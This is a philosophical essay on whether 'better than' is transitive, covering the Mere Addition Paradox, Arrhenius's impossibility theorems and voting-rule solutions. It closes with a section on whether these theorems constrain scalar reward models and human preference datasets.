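Anyone who keeps transitivity must reject one of the three verdicts, and Huemer rejects the verdict that Small is better than Large. He supports the verdict that Mixed is better than Small with his Modal Pareto Principle. Under this principle, one world is better than another if everyone who would exist in either would rationally prefer the first out of self-interest. The original hundred prefer Mixed because they gain a point, and the other 9,900 would rather live at 1 than not live at all. Anyone who counts only the original hundred should also agree that Mixed is better.

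Huemer argues that because Large has a higher total and average than Mixed, it could be worse only if equality made it worse, and almost nobody thinks equality is bad. This argument overlooks people who limit aggregation, who can welcome equality and still deny that gains of one point make up for losses of 89.

Huemer answers them with part of his explanation of why Small seems better than Large. People are poor at judging what small quantities add up to. Psychologists found that people were more willing to wear a seatbelt when told their lifetime risk of injury than when told the risk per trip. Huemer gives the example of a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick. Most people guess that folding it in half fifty times would make it less than a hundred feet thick, but it would be about 18 million miles thick. He thinks the same weakness explains the conviction that no number of mild headaches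 could be as bad as one death. Few people with that conviction also want a drastically lower speed limit, although it would save lives and the only downside would be inconvenience.

He also suspects a bias in how people compare two worlds: they may imagine living in each and choose the one they would enjoy more, which ignores how many others get to live. He also blames people's poor grasp of very large numbers and their tendency to picture a barely good life as a bad one.

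People also treat possible people differently from actual ones. A friend may reasonably tell a couple that it would be better not to have a third child, because the child, though she would have a good life, would leave them slightly worse off. If the couple have the child anyway and name her Sally, and the friend says twenty years later that it would have been better had Sally never been born, the remark seems outrageous, even though it is the same claim in the past tense.

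The spectrum of pains involves only one person, so the explanation that we overlook other people doesn't apply to it. The difficulty with large numbers does apply, since nobody can imagine 10⁵⁰ years. Huemer tests this explanation with pleasures, by shortening the intense one. Many people think that no amount of mild pleasure is as good as fifty years of ecstasy, but one second of ecstasy seems worse than a thousand years of mild pleasure. He infers that people make the first judgment because they fail to grasp how long the mild pleasure would have to last. A defender of cycles can reply that the two cases differ, because one second of ecstasy is too little to matter much.

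The main complaint against limiting aggregation was that the limit must fall between two almost identical experiences. Huemer's most damaging point, which he makes in a footnote and credits to Rachels himself, is that giving up transitivity doesn't remove such limits. A pleasure slightly less intense than ecstasy is better than an hour of ecstasy if it lasts long enough. The mildest pleasure, according to Rachels, is never better, however long it lasts. Somewhere between these two intensities there must be a point above which enough of a pleasure is better than the hour of ecstasy and below which no amount is. Someone who accepts the cycle can keep every comparison between neighbouring pleasures, but she must still accept a sharp break in how those neighbours compare with ecstasy.

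The joint statement by Zuber and colleagues surveys reasons to distrust the intuition against the repugnant conclusion, and cites Huemer for all four biases. The 29 signatories agreed that a theory may imply the conclusion and still be adequate, that the conflict among plausible principles is no reason to doubt that ethics is coherent, and that other features of a theory may be decisive. They took no common position on whether the conclusion is true, or even on whether avoiding it counts in a theory's favour.

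Their individual reasons include several that Huemer doesn't give. Some argue that a theory could imply the conclusion without recommending anything repugnant in practice, because the enormous population it requires may be impossible. Others doubt that a life "barely worth living" has a clear meaning before one has settled on a theory. The statement also quotes Parfit's last published view, from 2017, that one can't reject a strong argument just because its conclusion is implausible.

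None of the agreed claims is about transitivity, but if a theory need not avoid the repugnant conclusion, then avoiding it is a weaker reason to give transitivity up. This point doesn't apply to Rachels's example about pains, because no new people come into existence in it. The statement also mainly reports what its signatories believe, so it is a weaker argument than the work it cites.

### When good and bad experiences mix

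All the options in Rachels's sequence are bad, and all the options in its counterpart for pleasures are good. Someone who accepts cycles within each sequence could still hope to use the difference between good and bad to choose any of the pleasures over any of the pains. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, Nebel (2018) challenges this hope with a sequence of 26 possible lives that combine pleasure and pain and are equally long and otherwise neutral.

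| Life | Pleasure | Pain |
|---|---|---|
| First | About 100 million years, mild | 1 year of agony |
| Second | About 50 million years, slightly more intense | 2 years, slightly milder |
| … | … | … |
| Twenty-fifth | 6 years, just short of ecstasy | About 17 million years, mild |
| Twenty-sixth | 3 years of ecstasy | About 34 million years, milder still |

At each step the pleasure lasts half as long and is slightly more intense, while the pain lasts twice as long and is slightly milder. By the reasoning behind the original sequences, each life is worse than the one before it on both counts. But the same people who think a year of agony is worse than any amount of mild pain, and a few years of ecstasy better than any amount of mild pleasure, will judge the first life bad and the last one good.

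Nebel then adds what he calls the badness principle, that if something is bad, anything worse than it is also bad. The first life is bad and the second is worse, so the second is bad, and so is the third, which is worse than the second. After 25 steps it follows that the last life is bad, although it seemed good. This reasoning only compares each life with the next, so it doesn't use transitivity. Someone who accepts that the first life is bad and that each later life is worse than the one before, but denies that the last is bad, has to say that somewhere in the sequence a bad life is followed by a worse life that is *not* bad. This is stranger than believing that three options form a cycle.

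A defender of cycles might reject the badness principle. Temkin gives a parallel with hair in *Rethinking the Good*. A head starts out evenly covered, and each change makes the hair slightly less even but adds a great many hairs. Each change seems to make the head hairier, but eventually it has a bald patch six inches across. So a head might be hairier than a hairy head and still be bald. Nebel finds this hard to believe, because anything that helps to make one head hairier than another should also help to make that head hairy.

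Nebel gives two further reasons to accept the principle. First, linguists generally accept the same pattern for adjectives like "tall": anyone taller than a tall person is also tall, by the same standard. Second, if "better" means what there is most reason to prefer, as Temkin says, then denying the matching principle for goodness implies that someone who ought to want one thing, and ought to prefer a second thing to it, may have no reason to want the second. Nebel doubts that anyone could have such attitudes, let alone that reason could require them.

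Nebel admits that none of this is decisive. If "bad" just means worse than some fixed standard, such as never having lived, then the badness principle (that a life worse than a bad life is also bad) is a case of transitivity, with that standard as the third item. Someone who has already given up transitivity has no reason to grant it. Nebel's argument is stronger if a bad life is one that we have reason, on its own account, not to want. We then have even stronger reason not to want a worse life, so it is hard to deny that the worse life is also bad.

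The other escape is to say that nothing is good or bad, only better or worse than other things. Nebel considers several ways of softening this, including the idea that values shift with one's point of view. But we can fix the point of view by supposing we are deciding whether to create a person who would live one of these lives. It still seems good to create her with the last life and bad to create her with the first, even though each step still seems to make things worse.

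### Explaining the steps away

If the cycles aren't real, at least one step in each sequence must be mistaken, unless a long enough mild pain really is worse than the agony. Binmore and Voorhoeve's comparison with Zeno's paradox suggests a way to avoid the cycle while still accepting that a slightly milder pain can always be worse if it lasts long enough. For example, we could measure intensity from 1 to 100 and rank any pain above 50 as worse than any amount of pain at 50 or below. Within each group, we could rank pains by intensity times duration. This ranking is transitive, and for every pain there is still a slightly milder one that would be worse if it lasted long enough. From 51 we can drop to 50.5, then to 50.25, and so on, in ever smaller steps that never reach 50.

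Carlson replies that a drop of one fixed size seems just as acceptable from every starting point. But with drops of one point, the step from 50.5 to 49.5 fails, because no length of time at 49.5 is as bad as even a moment at 50.5. The Zeno defence therefore shows that the general claims are consistent as Binmore and Voorhoeve read them, but it does not remove the sharp limit. Carlson defended the argument only against this one objection and left open whether the argument succeeds.

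A limit is easier to defend if "worse" is vague. Someone with one dollar isn't rich, and one more dollar never seems to make the difference, yet a billionaire is rich. This is a sorites paradox, in which steps that each look harmless lead to an absurd conclusion. Nobody concludes from it that "richer than" isn't transitive. The economist Mozaffar Qizilbash argues that the spectrum examples also involve vagueness, so one can keep transitivity and still hold that no amount of a mild pain is as bad as agony.

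Defenders of cycles reply that the two arguments differ. We accept the steps about wealth because a dollar is too little to matter, whereas each step in the spectrum of pains involves a large and definite change for the worse. Nebel answers with the example of health. It seems that a slight rise in blood sugar, combined with a great improvement in blood pressure, could never make a healthy person unhealthy. But if her blood sugar keeps rising, she will become ill, however good everything else is. With concepts like these, we assume that a small loss in one respect can't be decisive when there is a large gain in another, and this assumption fails when we apply it enough times.

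His mixed lives make the likeness closer. Read from last to first, they form a standard sorites argument. Its premises are that the last life isn't bad, and that if a life isn't bad, neither is one with twice as much slightly milder pleasure and half as much slightly sharper pain. Its conclusion is that the first life isn't bad.

How to explain the faulty step depends on one's theory of vagueness. On one theory, the lives turn from good to bad, or from bad to neutral, at an exact point, but nobody can know where it is. On another, the general claim about steps is false even though no particular step is definitely the one that fails. Nebel offers the diagnosis tentatively. He doesn't rule out that enough mild discomfort would be worse than a year of agony, though he finds that hard to accept.

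Vagueness explains how a step could fail without our noticing, but not why people judge every step so confidently. Voorhoeve has suggested that they use a shortcut: when two options are similar in one respect and very different in another, people tend to ignore the first and decide by the second. Neighbouring pains are similar in intensity and very different in duration, so people decide by duration. The first and last pains differ greatly in both, so the shortcut no longer applies and intensity can outweigh duration. People who use this shortcut can therefore make cyclic judgments even if their underlying values are transitive.

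Muñoz's rule for populations has nearly the same structure as Voorhoeve's shortcut. It ranks two populations by total wellbeing when their averages are close, and by average wellbeing when they are far apart. Muñoz offers the rule as a model of what could make one population better than another, while Voorhoeve's shortcut describes how people judge. The two accounts can predict the same answers, so we can't use a survey like Temkin's to decide which is right. Temkin and Rachels have thought about the steps for decades and still find them compelling, which counts somewhat against the shortcut, although some optical illusions also persist after we have measured the lines.

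## What the impossibility theorems prove without transitivity

Even if "better than" can form a cycle, giving up transitivity may not solve the paradox. Philosophers have turned the Mere Addition Paradox and similar arguments into impossibility theorems, each proving that no ranking of populations meets a set of conditions that are all hard to deny. The usual versions assume transitivity, so they leave open whether dropping it would let us keep every other condition. In *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity*, Arrhenius proves that the conditions still conflict even if we replace transitivity with weaker assumptions that are also hard to give up.

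### The conditions and the transitive proof

Arrhenius's simplest theorem uses the three principles behind the Mere Addition Paradox as its conditions. Quality implies that Small is better than Large, Non-Anti Egalitarianism that Large is better than Mixed, and Dominance Addition that Mixed is better than Small. If "better than" is transitive, these rankings contradict one another.

In *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL*, Parent and Benzmüller (2024) used Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant for higher-order logic, to check a closely related argument. This was Parfit's version of the paradox, in which A is better than B, B is better than A+, and A+ is at least as good as A. In their system, one option is at least as good as another if it is permissible when the choice is between those two, and what is permissible depends on a ranking of possible worlds. When they assumed that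 this ranking was transitive, the software derived a contradiction. Without that assumption, it found a consistent model with three worlds, in which the first is better than the second, the second is better than the third, and the third is exactly as good as the first.

Parent and Benzmüller also tested assumptions weaker than transitivity, using three definitions of what makes a world "best". Acyclicity was consistent with Parfit's verdicts under all three definitions. Quasi-transitivity, which requires "better than" to be transitive but not "equally good", was consistent with them under two definitions, and under the third only if there are infinitely many worlds. They conclude that one can weaken transitivity instead of abandoning it.

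That solution would give up little, but it does not carry over to Small, Mixed and Large. Parent and Benzmüller's assumptions apply to worlds, and in their system a population corresponds to a set of worlds. If the ranking of the populations themselves were quasi-transitive, A would have to be better than A+, which Parfit's verdicts deny. Parfit's verdicts need not form a cycle, but the three about Small, Mixed and Large do, so those three are incompatible with any rule that forbids cycles among populations.

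### Maximality in place of transitivity

Arrhenius replaces transitivity with Maximality, the requirement that every set of options contains at least one that is not worse than any other. This is much weaker than requiring a ranking from best to worst, since a set can meet it even if no two of its members are comparable. Arrhenius also lets the comparison between two populations depend on which other options are in the set.

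He proves that even a ranking this loose cannot satisfy Quality, Non-Anti Egalitarianism, Dominance Addition and Maximality together. By the first three conditions, Small is worse than Mixed, Mixed is worse than Large, and Large is worse than Small. Each population in this set of three is worse than another, so Maximality fails. The proof never combines two comparisons to reach a third, so it doesn't use transitivity.

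The top cycle isn't news to someone who already accepts it, but she may have hoped that her ranking could still guide her choices. The theorem rules this out for a choice among these three, because whichever she picks, she could have picked a better one. Planning ahead might save her from a money pump, where the options come one offer at a time, but here she has all three at once. Letting the ranking vary with the available options doesn't help, because the conditions apply in every set. Someone who says that Mixed stops being better than Small once Large is available rejects Dominance Addition.

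Some cycles need even less than these conditions. The Pareto principle holds that an outcome is better if it is better for someone and worse for no one. We could extend it to outcomes with different populations by considering only the people who exist in both. Suppose the first of three outcomes contains Ann at welfare level 2 and Bob at 1, the second contains Bob at 2 and Cat at 1, and the third contains Cat at 2 and Ann at 1. The second is better than the first for Bob, the third is better than the second for Cat, and the first is better than the third for Ann. This cycle arises without aggregation, because no one's gain has to outweigh another person's loss. *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles* (2025) credits Temkin with a simple example of the conflict between an extended Pareto principle and acyclicity, and proves that even a very limited extension violates acyclicity.

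Arrhenius's more complicated theorems also produce a cycle of populations, and *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) describes the impossibility theorems of population ethics the same way.

### From "better" to "wrong to choose"

Consequentialists hold that an action is right only if its outcome is at least as good as that of every alternative. In a top cycle no outcome meets this test, so on their view every available action is wrong. One response is to stop deriving duties from a ranking of outcomes. The philosopher David Boonin suggested that the paradox about goodness has no satisfying solution, but that we can solve a parallel paradox about what we ought to do.

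This hope has some basis. Suppose someone holds that, when only two options are available, we may choose Mixed over Small, ought to choose Large over Mixed, and ought to choose Small over Large. She also holds that we ought to choose Small when all three are available. These judgments are consistent, because what we may do can depend on which other options we have.

We could get a contradiction by adding Gregory Kavka's principle that if P is permissible when the only alternative is Q, and Q is permissible when the only alternative is R, then P is permissible when all three are available. This would make Large permissible in the choice among all three populations.

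Parfit gave a counterexample to Kavka's principle. It may be permissible for a woman to have a child with a mild disability when the only alternative is to have no child. It may also be permissible to have no child when the only alternative is to have the same child without the disability. But if all three options are available, it seems wrong to have the child with the disability, since the child could have been spared it.

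Arrhenius agrees that Kavka's principle fails, but argues that some relations between actions hold whatever other actions are available. Suppose you can spend Sunday helping either George or Tony in the garden, and you have no reason to prefer helping one over the other. If helping Tony is wrong, perhaps because you promised the day to your aunt, then helping George is wrong too. If one is wrong in a given situation, so is the other, though neither has to be wrong in general.

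Three of the conditions in his normative theorem follow this pattern. The full list, with other things equal, is:

- **Normative Egalitarian Dominance.** If two populations have the same size, one is perfectly equal, and everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other, then it is wrong to choose the other whenever both are available.
- **Normative Non-Anti Egalitarianism.** If it is wrong in some situation to choose a perfectly equal population, then it is also wrong there to choose an unequal one of the same size with a lower average.
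- **Normative Dominance Addition.** Suppose one population would result from another if everyone in it gained and any number of people with positive welfare joined them. If it is wrong in some situation to choose the enlarged population, then it is also wrong there to choose the original.
- **Normative Quality.** For at least one population of equal and very good lives, if it is wrong in some situation to choose it, then it is also wrong there to choose any population with very low positive welfare.
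- **Separate Satisfiability.** In every situation, the agent has at least one action that would not be wrong.

The theorem is that no moral theory satisfies all five. To prove it, we add a fourth option, Improved, which is a population of 10,000 people at welfare 3. Suppose these four populations are the planner's only options.

| Option | Why it is wrong to choose | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Large: 10,000 at 2 | Everyone could have 3 in Improved | Normative Egalitarian Dominance |
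| Mixed: 100 at 91 and 9,900 at 1 | Large is wrong, and Mixed is less equal with a lower average | Normative Non-Anti Egalitarianism |
| Small: 100 at 90 | Mixed is wrong, and it gives the hundred a point more and adds lives worth living | Normative Dominance Addition |
| Improved: 10,000 at 3 | Small is wrong, and the lives in Improved have very low welfare | Normative Quality |

Every option is now wrong, which violates Separate Satisfiability.

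The proof needs the fourth option, Improved, because three of the conditions apply only if some option is already wrong. With only Small, Mixed and Large available, a theory could permit all three, and none of those conditions would apply. Adding Improved makes Large wrong without relying on any other judgment about wrongness.

One might object that giving everyone a little more is generous but not required. Arrhenius replies that nobody makes a sacrifice, since the planner loses nothing by choosing the better outcome. He adds that the theorem requires the condition only when the worse-off population has very low welfare, as Large does.

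### Dilemmas and silence

Someone could accept that every option is wrong. The planner would then face a moral dilemma, which may be unsurprising in a choice among whole populations. Her intuitions would still guide her in other choices and give her a reason to avoid situations like this one.

Arrhenius is sceptical of such dilemmas. He takes Separate Satisfiability from Jan Österberg and defends it by arguing that it should at least be logically possible not to do wrong. Nobody could meet the demands of a theory that violates it, however powerful or knowledgeable they were. Some philosophers accept dilemmas that result from earlier wrongdoing, such as making two promises that cannot both be kept. Exempting these cases from Separate Satisfiability doesn't affect the theorem, because the planner could face these four options without having done anything wrong.

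A consequentialist could instead avoid judging such cases by calling an action wrong only if some alternative is right. In a top cycle no action is right, so none is wrong either. But suppose we add a fifth option in which 10,000 people live in misery. Choosing it is clearly wrong, yet still no option is at least as good as every other, so the theory does not count the choice as wrong.

We could repair the rule by forbidding any option that is worse than every member of the top cycle. The repaired rule forbids the miserable population and permits the other four. But it violates Normative Egalitarian Dominance, because it permits Large, which gives each person 2, even when the planner could have given the same number of people 3 each. The theorem implies that any such repair will violate at least one of its conditions.

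Anyone who wants guidance and rejects dilemmas must therefore give up one of the other conditions, and the choices are the same as with transitivity. The total principle violates Quality. Average and critical-level views violate Dominance Addition, and views that limit aggregation violate Non-Anti Egalitarianism.

Dominance Addition was already the most doubtful condition, and Arrhenius concedes that its normative version has a further problem. Suppose the couple in Parfit's example would be happier with a child. If it is wrong for them to have a child with a disability because they could have prevented her disability, Normative Dominance Addition implies that it is also wrong for them to have no child. That doesn't follow, because being able to prevent a child's disability is no objection to having no child.

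Arrhenius can replace the condition with two others that are much harder to deny, so rejecting it doesn't end the difficulty. Roughly, the first is that for some number of horrible lives, it would be wrong to add them if we could instead add some number of people with lives worth living. The second is that it would be wrong to give one person a very small benefit if we could instead give some very large benefit to a vast number of people. Even someone who limits aggregation can accept the second condition, since each of the many would gain far more than the one. No theory that satisfies Separate Satisfiability can combine these two conditions with Normative Egalitarian Dominance, a version of Quality and an egalitarian condition weaker than Non-Anti Egalitarianism. Anyone whose solution deals only with Small, Mixed and Large therefore still has to answer this stronger theorem.

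### Cycles below the top

Not every cycle makes choice difficult. If the fourth option is 10,000 people at 95 instead of 10,000 people at 3, the planner should choose it, and she doesn't need to rank the other three.

The normative conditions give the same answer. Large is wrong because everyone could have had 95. Mixed is wrong because Large is, and Small is wrong because Mixed is. But Normative Quality applies only to populations with very low welfare, so it does not make the new option wrong. Even the theory that gave no answer for top cycles gives a right answer here, because one outcome is at least as good as every other.

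Maximality still fails, because it covers every set of populations, including the set of Small, Mixed and Large. But a planner only needs an option that is not worse than any other option she actually has. A cycle below the top is therefore harmless while the better option remains available, but if that option disappears, the cycle is at the top again.

### Choosing from a cycle with voting rules

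Some philosophers have dealt with top cycles by borrowing methods that voting theorists developed for Condorcet cycles. Some of those methods choose an option by lottery, but the proposals below divide the options into permissible and wrong ones. These proposals start from the asymmetry that we ought not to create bad lives but need not create good ones.

In *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, Thomas (2019) accepts that "better than" is transitive but argues that this asymmetry makes "ought to choose x over y" intransitive. He first considers the Harm Minimization View, which requires choosing the option with the least total harm. On this view, the harm to a person in an option is measured by how much better off she could have been in another available option.

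Suppose the same hundred people exist in Small, Mixed and Large, and the same 9,900 others exist in Mixed and Large. The options form the usual cycle when compared in pairs. When all three are available, Small contains 100 points of harm, because each of its members could have had 91. Mixed contains 9,900, because each of the extra people could have had 2. Large contains 8,900, because each of the original hundred could have had 91. Small has the least harm, so the planner must choose it. On this view Mixed is wrong and Small is not, which violates Normative Dominance Addition.

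Thomas rejects the Harm Minimization View partly because of an example from Jacob Ross:

| Option | Adam | Eve |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | does not exist |
| Second | 20 | 20 |
| Third | −200 | 100 |

The second option is the Condorcet winner, meaning that we ought to choose it over each of the others in a two-way choice. But it contains 80 points of harm, because Eve could have had 100, while the first option contains only 10. The view therefore requires us to choose the first option, merely because a terrible third option would have been better for Eve. Thomas argues that we ought to choose the Condorcet winner whenever there is one.

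For choices without a Condorcet winner, he proposes a rule based on the beatpath method from voting theory (Schulze 2019, *A new monotonic, clone-independent, reversal symmetric, and Condorcet-consistent single-winner election method*). The method uses the strength of each pairwise win as well as its direction. A path from x to y is a chain of options in which each wins against the next, and it is only as strong as its weakest win. Option x beats y if the strongest path from x to y is stronger than the strongest path back. The method chooses an option that no other option beats in this sense.

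To apply the method to populations, we need a measure of how strong each win is. As an illustration, we can use the net gain to the people who exist in both options:

| Win | Net gain to people in both |
|---|---|
| Small over Large | 100 × 88 = 8,800 |
| Large over Mixed | 9,900 − 8,900 = 1,000 |
| Mixed over Small | 100 × 1 = 100 |

The path from Small to Mixed through Large has a strength of 1,000, while the only path from Mixed to Small has a strength of 100, so Small beats Mixed. Small also beats Large, because the path from Large back to Small includes the same win of strength 100. The method therefore chooses Small, and with these strengths it too violates Normative Dominance Addition. When three options form a cycle, the method is equivalent to ignoring the weakest win.

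This avoids Muñoz's complaint about majority rule, because a tiny advantage no longer counts for as much as a huge one. But the planner must choose Mixed when only Small and Mixed are available, and Small when Large is added, even though she doesn't choose Large.

The result also depends on how strictly we read the asymmetry. On what Thomas calls the hard version, it is wrong to create good lives if doing so even slightly lowers the average welfare of people who would exist anyway. This version gives the cycle above. On a typical soft version, we may lower that average to create good lives as long as total welfare doesn't fall. Large is then permissible even when the only alternative is Small, because Large has the higher total. The soft version therefore gives up the verdict behind Quality before any voting rule applies. Thomas doesn't commit to either version.

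Abelard Podgorski treats the choice as a tournament based on people's complaints, as Thornley explains in *The Procreation Asymmetry, Improvable-Life Avoidance, and Impairable-Life Acceptance*. A person who exists in two options has a complaint against the one in which she is worse off, equal to the difference in her welfare. If she exists in only one of them and her life there is bad, she has a complaint against that option. If her life there is good, its welfare counts as an answer to other people's complaints against the option. One option defeats another if the unanswered complaints against it are weaker than those against the other.

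Option A *covers* option B if A defeats B and everything that B defeats. Podgorski permits every option that no other option covers.

With the same people as before, Mixed defeats Small, because the original hundred have complaints totaling 100 against Small and nobody has a complaint against Mixed. Large defeats Mixed, because complaints total 9,900 against Mixed and 8,900 against Large. But Small and Large tie. Nobody has a complaint against Small, and the original hundred's complaints against Large, which total 8,800, are offset by the 19,800 points of welfare that the 9,900 extra people have there. Mixed covers Small, because it defeats Small and Small defeats nothing. Large doesn't cover Mixed, because Mixed defeats Small and Large doesn't. The planner may therefore choose Mixed or Large but not Small, which violates Normative Quality.

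If we add Improved, the rule also violates Normative Non-Anti Egalitarianism. Improved defeats both Large and Mixed. It covers Large, so choosing Large becomes wrong. But it doesn't cover Mixed, because Mixed defeats Small and Improved only ties with Small. The planner may therefore choose Mixed but not Large.

Thornley shows that this kind of protection can have strange results. Suppose we can either give Amy a life at 100, or give her a life at 0 and create Bobby at 2. Amy has a complaint of 100 against the second option, and Bobby's life offsets only 2 of it, so we must choose the first. Now add a third option in which only Bobby exists, at 1. The second option defeats the third, because Bobby is better off at 2. The first option only ties with the third, so it no longer covers the second. It therefore becomes permissible to give Amy a life at 0 instead of 100, merely because we could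 also have given Bobby a slightly worse life.

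## Does the theorem carry over to a learned reward?

In 2018 the computer scientist Peter Eckersley argued in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that Arrhenius's theorems affect any AI system that ranks outcomes by a single objective and makes decisions about people's lives. One of his examples is a program that allocates doctors' time, laboratory tests and money, and so trades some patients' life span against other patients' quality of life or fertility. Britain's National Health Service already makes such trades by counting years of life weighted by quality, and he thought the theorems applied to that measure too.

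Eckersley argued that learning an objective from people's choices, instead of writing it down, doesn't avoid the conflict if the system still ranks every outcome in a single order. He added that the conflict would also show up in the training data, because supervisors' choices over a series of pairs would reflect it. His claim about ranking is mathematical and holds for scalar reward models, with some qualifications, but the theorems don't guarantee his prediction about supervisors.

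### What a single score rules out

Suppose a reward model scores three answers to the same prompt, which differ only in whether they recommend Small, Mixed or Large. To agree with all three verdicts, it would have to score Small above Large, Large above Mixed, and Mixed above Small. No three numbers can be ordered this way. Equal scores would also contradict a verdict, because they rank neither population as better. The model therefore contradicts at least one verdict whatever its training data, even if no rater ever compared two populations. The verdict it contradicts may depend on how it generalises from comparisons of recipes and cover letters, and its developers would have to look at the scores to find out.

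A reward model can still produce a cycle across prompts, because it scores an answer together with its prompt, and Bradley–Terry training compares only answers to the same prompt. For example, one prompt might ask whether Small or Large is better, another might ask about Large and Mixed, and a third about Mixed and Small. The model can score Small higher in the first case, Large in the second and Mixed in the third. These rankings form a cycle even though the model gives each answer a single number under each prompt. Transitivity is guaranteed only among answers to the same prompt. The scores also depend on wording, so they rank populations only if we hold the wording fixed.

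The general conditions, unlike the three verdicts, conflict only if populations can be any size. If the model only has to rank populations of up to 10,000 people, the total principle satisfies all three of Quality, Dominance Addition and Non-Anti Egalitarianism. Quality requires only that one excellent population be better than every drab one. A population of 10,000 people at 90 has a total of 900,000, which is more than any drab population within the limit can reach.

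This bears on an objection Eckersley considered, which is that present systems change the world too little for the theorems to matter. He answered that bureaucracies already face the same tensions in their decisions, and that people easily make a series of small decisions that leads to bad results. The tensions are real, but a hospital with a fixed number of patients faces a hard trade-off between those patients, not a contradiction among these three conditions.

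Another reply is to use a better formula, such as a weighted sum of total and average welfare. If we multiply the average by 200 and add the total, Small scores 27,000, Large 20,400 and Mixed 19,380, so Small comes first. But any population of more than 13,300 people at welfare 2 scores higher than Small. Eckersley points out more generally that if technology allowed a much larger population, weights that suit today's would stop giving the average any influence. More complicated formulas have the same problem if the value they give to total welfare can grow without limit.

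Another option is to accept one of the unwelcome conclusions, as Huemer accepts the repugnant conclusion. Eckersley thought it irresponsible to build such a choice into a system while people disagree so widely about which conclusion to accept. But anyone who ranks populations by a scalar reward makes that choice, perhaps without noticing. Eckersley preferred to let a system treat some comparisons as uncertain. A model that scores pairs could instead keep all three verdicts, but it would then violate Maximality.

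### What a preference dataset can show

The prediction about supervisors is harder to defend. Arrhenius's theorems concern principles that cover all possible populations. They don't imply that any particular person accepts all the principles, or that anyone has compared the populations on which the principles conflict. A supervisor who accepts the total principle will always choose Large over Small and never contradict herself. A finite dataset may therefore contain no cycle, and some datasets couldn't contain one.

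A cycle among answers needs at least three answers to one prompt, and someone has to compare all three pairs. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which presents a dataset of human preferences between long answers to questions, points out that even three answers may not be enough to test for a cycle. If raters prefer B to both A and C, neither result of comparing A with C can complete a cycle.

Some datasets have more answers per prompt but still leave out the comparisons that could reveal a cycle. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) describes 5,386 pairs of answers to 2,243 prompts, with an average of 1.05 accepted and 2.32 rejected answers per prompt. Each pair consists of an accepted answer and a rejected one, and nobody compared the rejected answers with one another. In a cycle, every answer wins one comparison and loses another, so these data can't contain a cycle unless the same answer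 is accepted in one pair and rejected in another.

Large numbers of votes don't solve the problem if people cast them on different prompts. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined data from Arena, a website where visitors choose between answers from two models. For pairs of models with at least 200 clear votes, over 99.9% of the prompts on which visitors compared the two had only one vote, which isn't enough to establish what a majority would prefer. These data could show a cycle among models, in which each beats the next on average over many prompts, but that is different from a cycle among answers.

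UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, is more promising. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) reports that it has four answers to each prompt, each rated on four dimensions such as helpfulness and honesty. Four answers give six pairs and four groups of three. NVIDIA's HelpSteer dataset is similar: most of its prompts have at most four answers, as *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) notes, and each answer has separate scores for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. But researchers have to derive the pairwise preferences from these scores. If they combine an answer's scores into one number, they rule out cycles. If they instead prefer the answer in each pair that wins on most attributes, cycles can appear, as they did for Muñoz's three philosophers.

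The lack of cycles in most preference data is therefore weak evidence that people's preferences are transitive. The theorem still applies to a reward model trained on such data. Even if the comparisons are perfectly consistent, the model will assign scores to Small, Mixed and Large when given them as inputs, and those scores will contradict one of the verdicts.

Eckersley recognised part of this difficulty. He suggested that we might treat a system's learned comparisons as too sparse and unstable to commit it to any overall order. Transitivity would then be a goal, and the system might have to keep records of its past choices and come to regret some of them as it learned more.

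### When scores can match the majority

Liu and colleagues prove that, when raters have compared every pair of answers and there are no ties, a reward model can represent the majority preferences if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. Here, representing the preferences only requires that the answer the majority prefers in each pair get the higher score, by any margin. Bradley–Terry scores must also reproduce the size of each majority, so they can fail to fit even when there is no cycle.

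Half of the proof is immediate, because scores can't form a cycle. For the other half, suppose there is no cycle. We line up the answers so that each beats the next, adding them one at a time. If the new answer beats any answer already in the line, we put it immediately before the first one it beats. It lost to everything earlier, so any answer now directly in front of it beats it, and each answer in the line still beats the next. If it beats none of them, we put it at the end.

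Once every answer is in the line, each must beat all the later ones, not just the next one. If a later answer beat an earlier one, there would be a cycle down the line from the earlier to the later and back. We can therefore give the answers descending scores that match the majority on every pair.

Checking groups of three is enough to tell whether a set of answers contains a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A. If D beats B, then B, C and D form a cycle of three. If B beats D, then A, B and D form one. Any longer cycle can be shortened in the same way until it has three members.

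Together with Arrhenius's theorem, this result gives a precise version of Eckersley's argument. If most raters prefer Mixed to Small, most prefer Large to Mixed, and most prefer Small to Large, no reward model can match all three majority preferences. Neither theorem shows that majorities have these preferences.

Liu and colleagues also ask how likely cycles are. They assume that each rater has a strict ranking of all the answers, and they start with the simplest model, in which each rater's ranking is equally likely to be any of the possible ones and is independent of the others'. With three raters and three answers, the chance of a cycle is 1 in 18. If there are more answers, we can divide them into separate groups of three, each with its own 1-in-18 chance. With n answers,

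$$P(\text{cycle}) \;\ge\; 1 - \left(\tfrac{17}{18}\right)^{\lfloor n/3 \rfloor}.$$

This chance is at least 43% for 30 answers and over 99% for 300. With three or more raters, it approaches certainty exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. With three answers and this model of rankings, it stays below 9% however many raters there are, so *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) is wrong to describe it as approaching certainty as the number of raters grows.

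Random rankings are a poor model of real judgments because some answers are plainly better than others. Liu and colleagues therefore prove a similar result for the Luce model, which gives each answer a positive weight. A rater picks her favourite with probability proportional to its weight, then picks her second choice from the rest in the same way, and so on. If all the weights lie between fixed limits, a cycle again becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows.

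This second result guarantees much less for realistic numbers. If the largest weight is twice the smallest, the proof's lower bound on the chance of a cycle is less than 1% with three raters and 300 answers, and less than one in a trillion with eleven raters. The true chance may be much higher, but there is reason to expect cycles to become rarer as more people vote.

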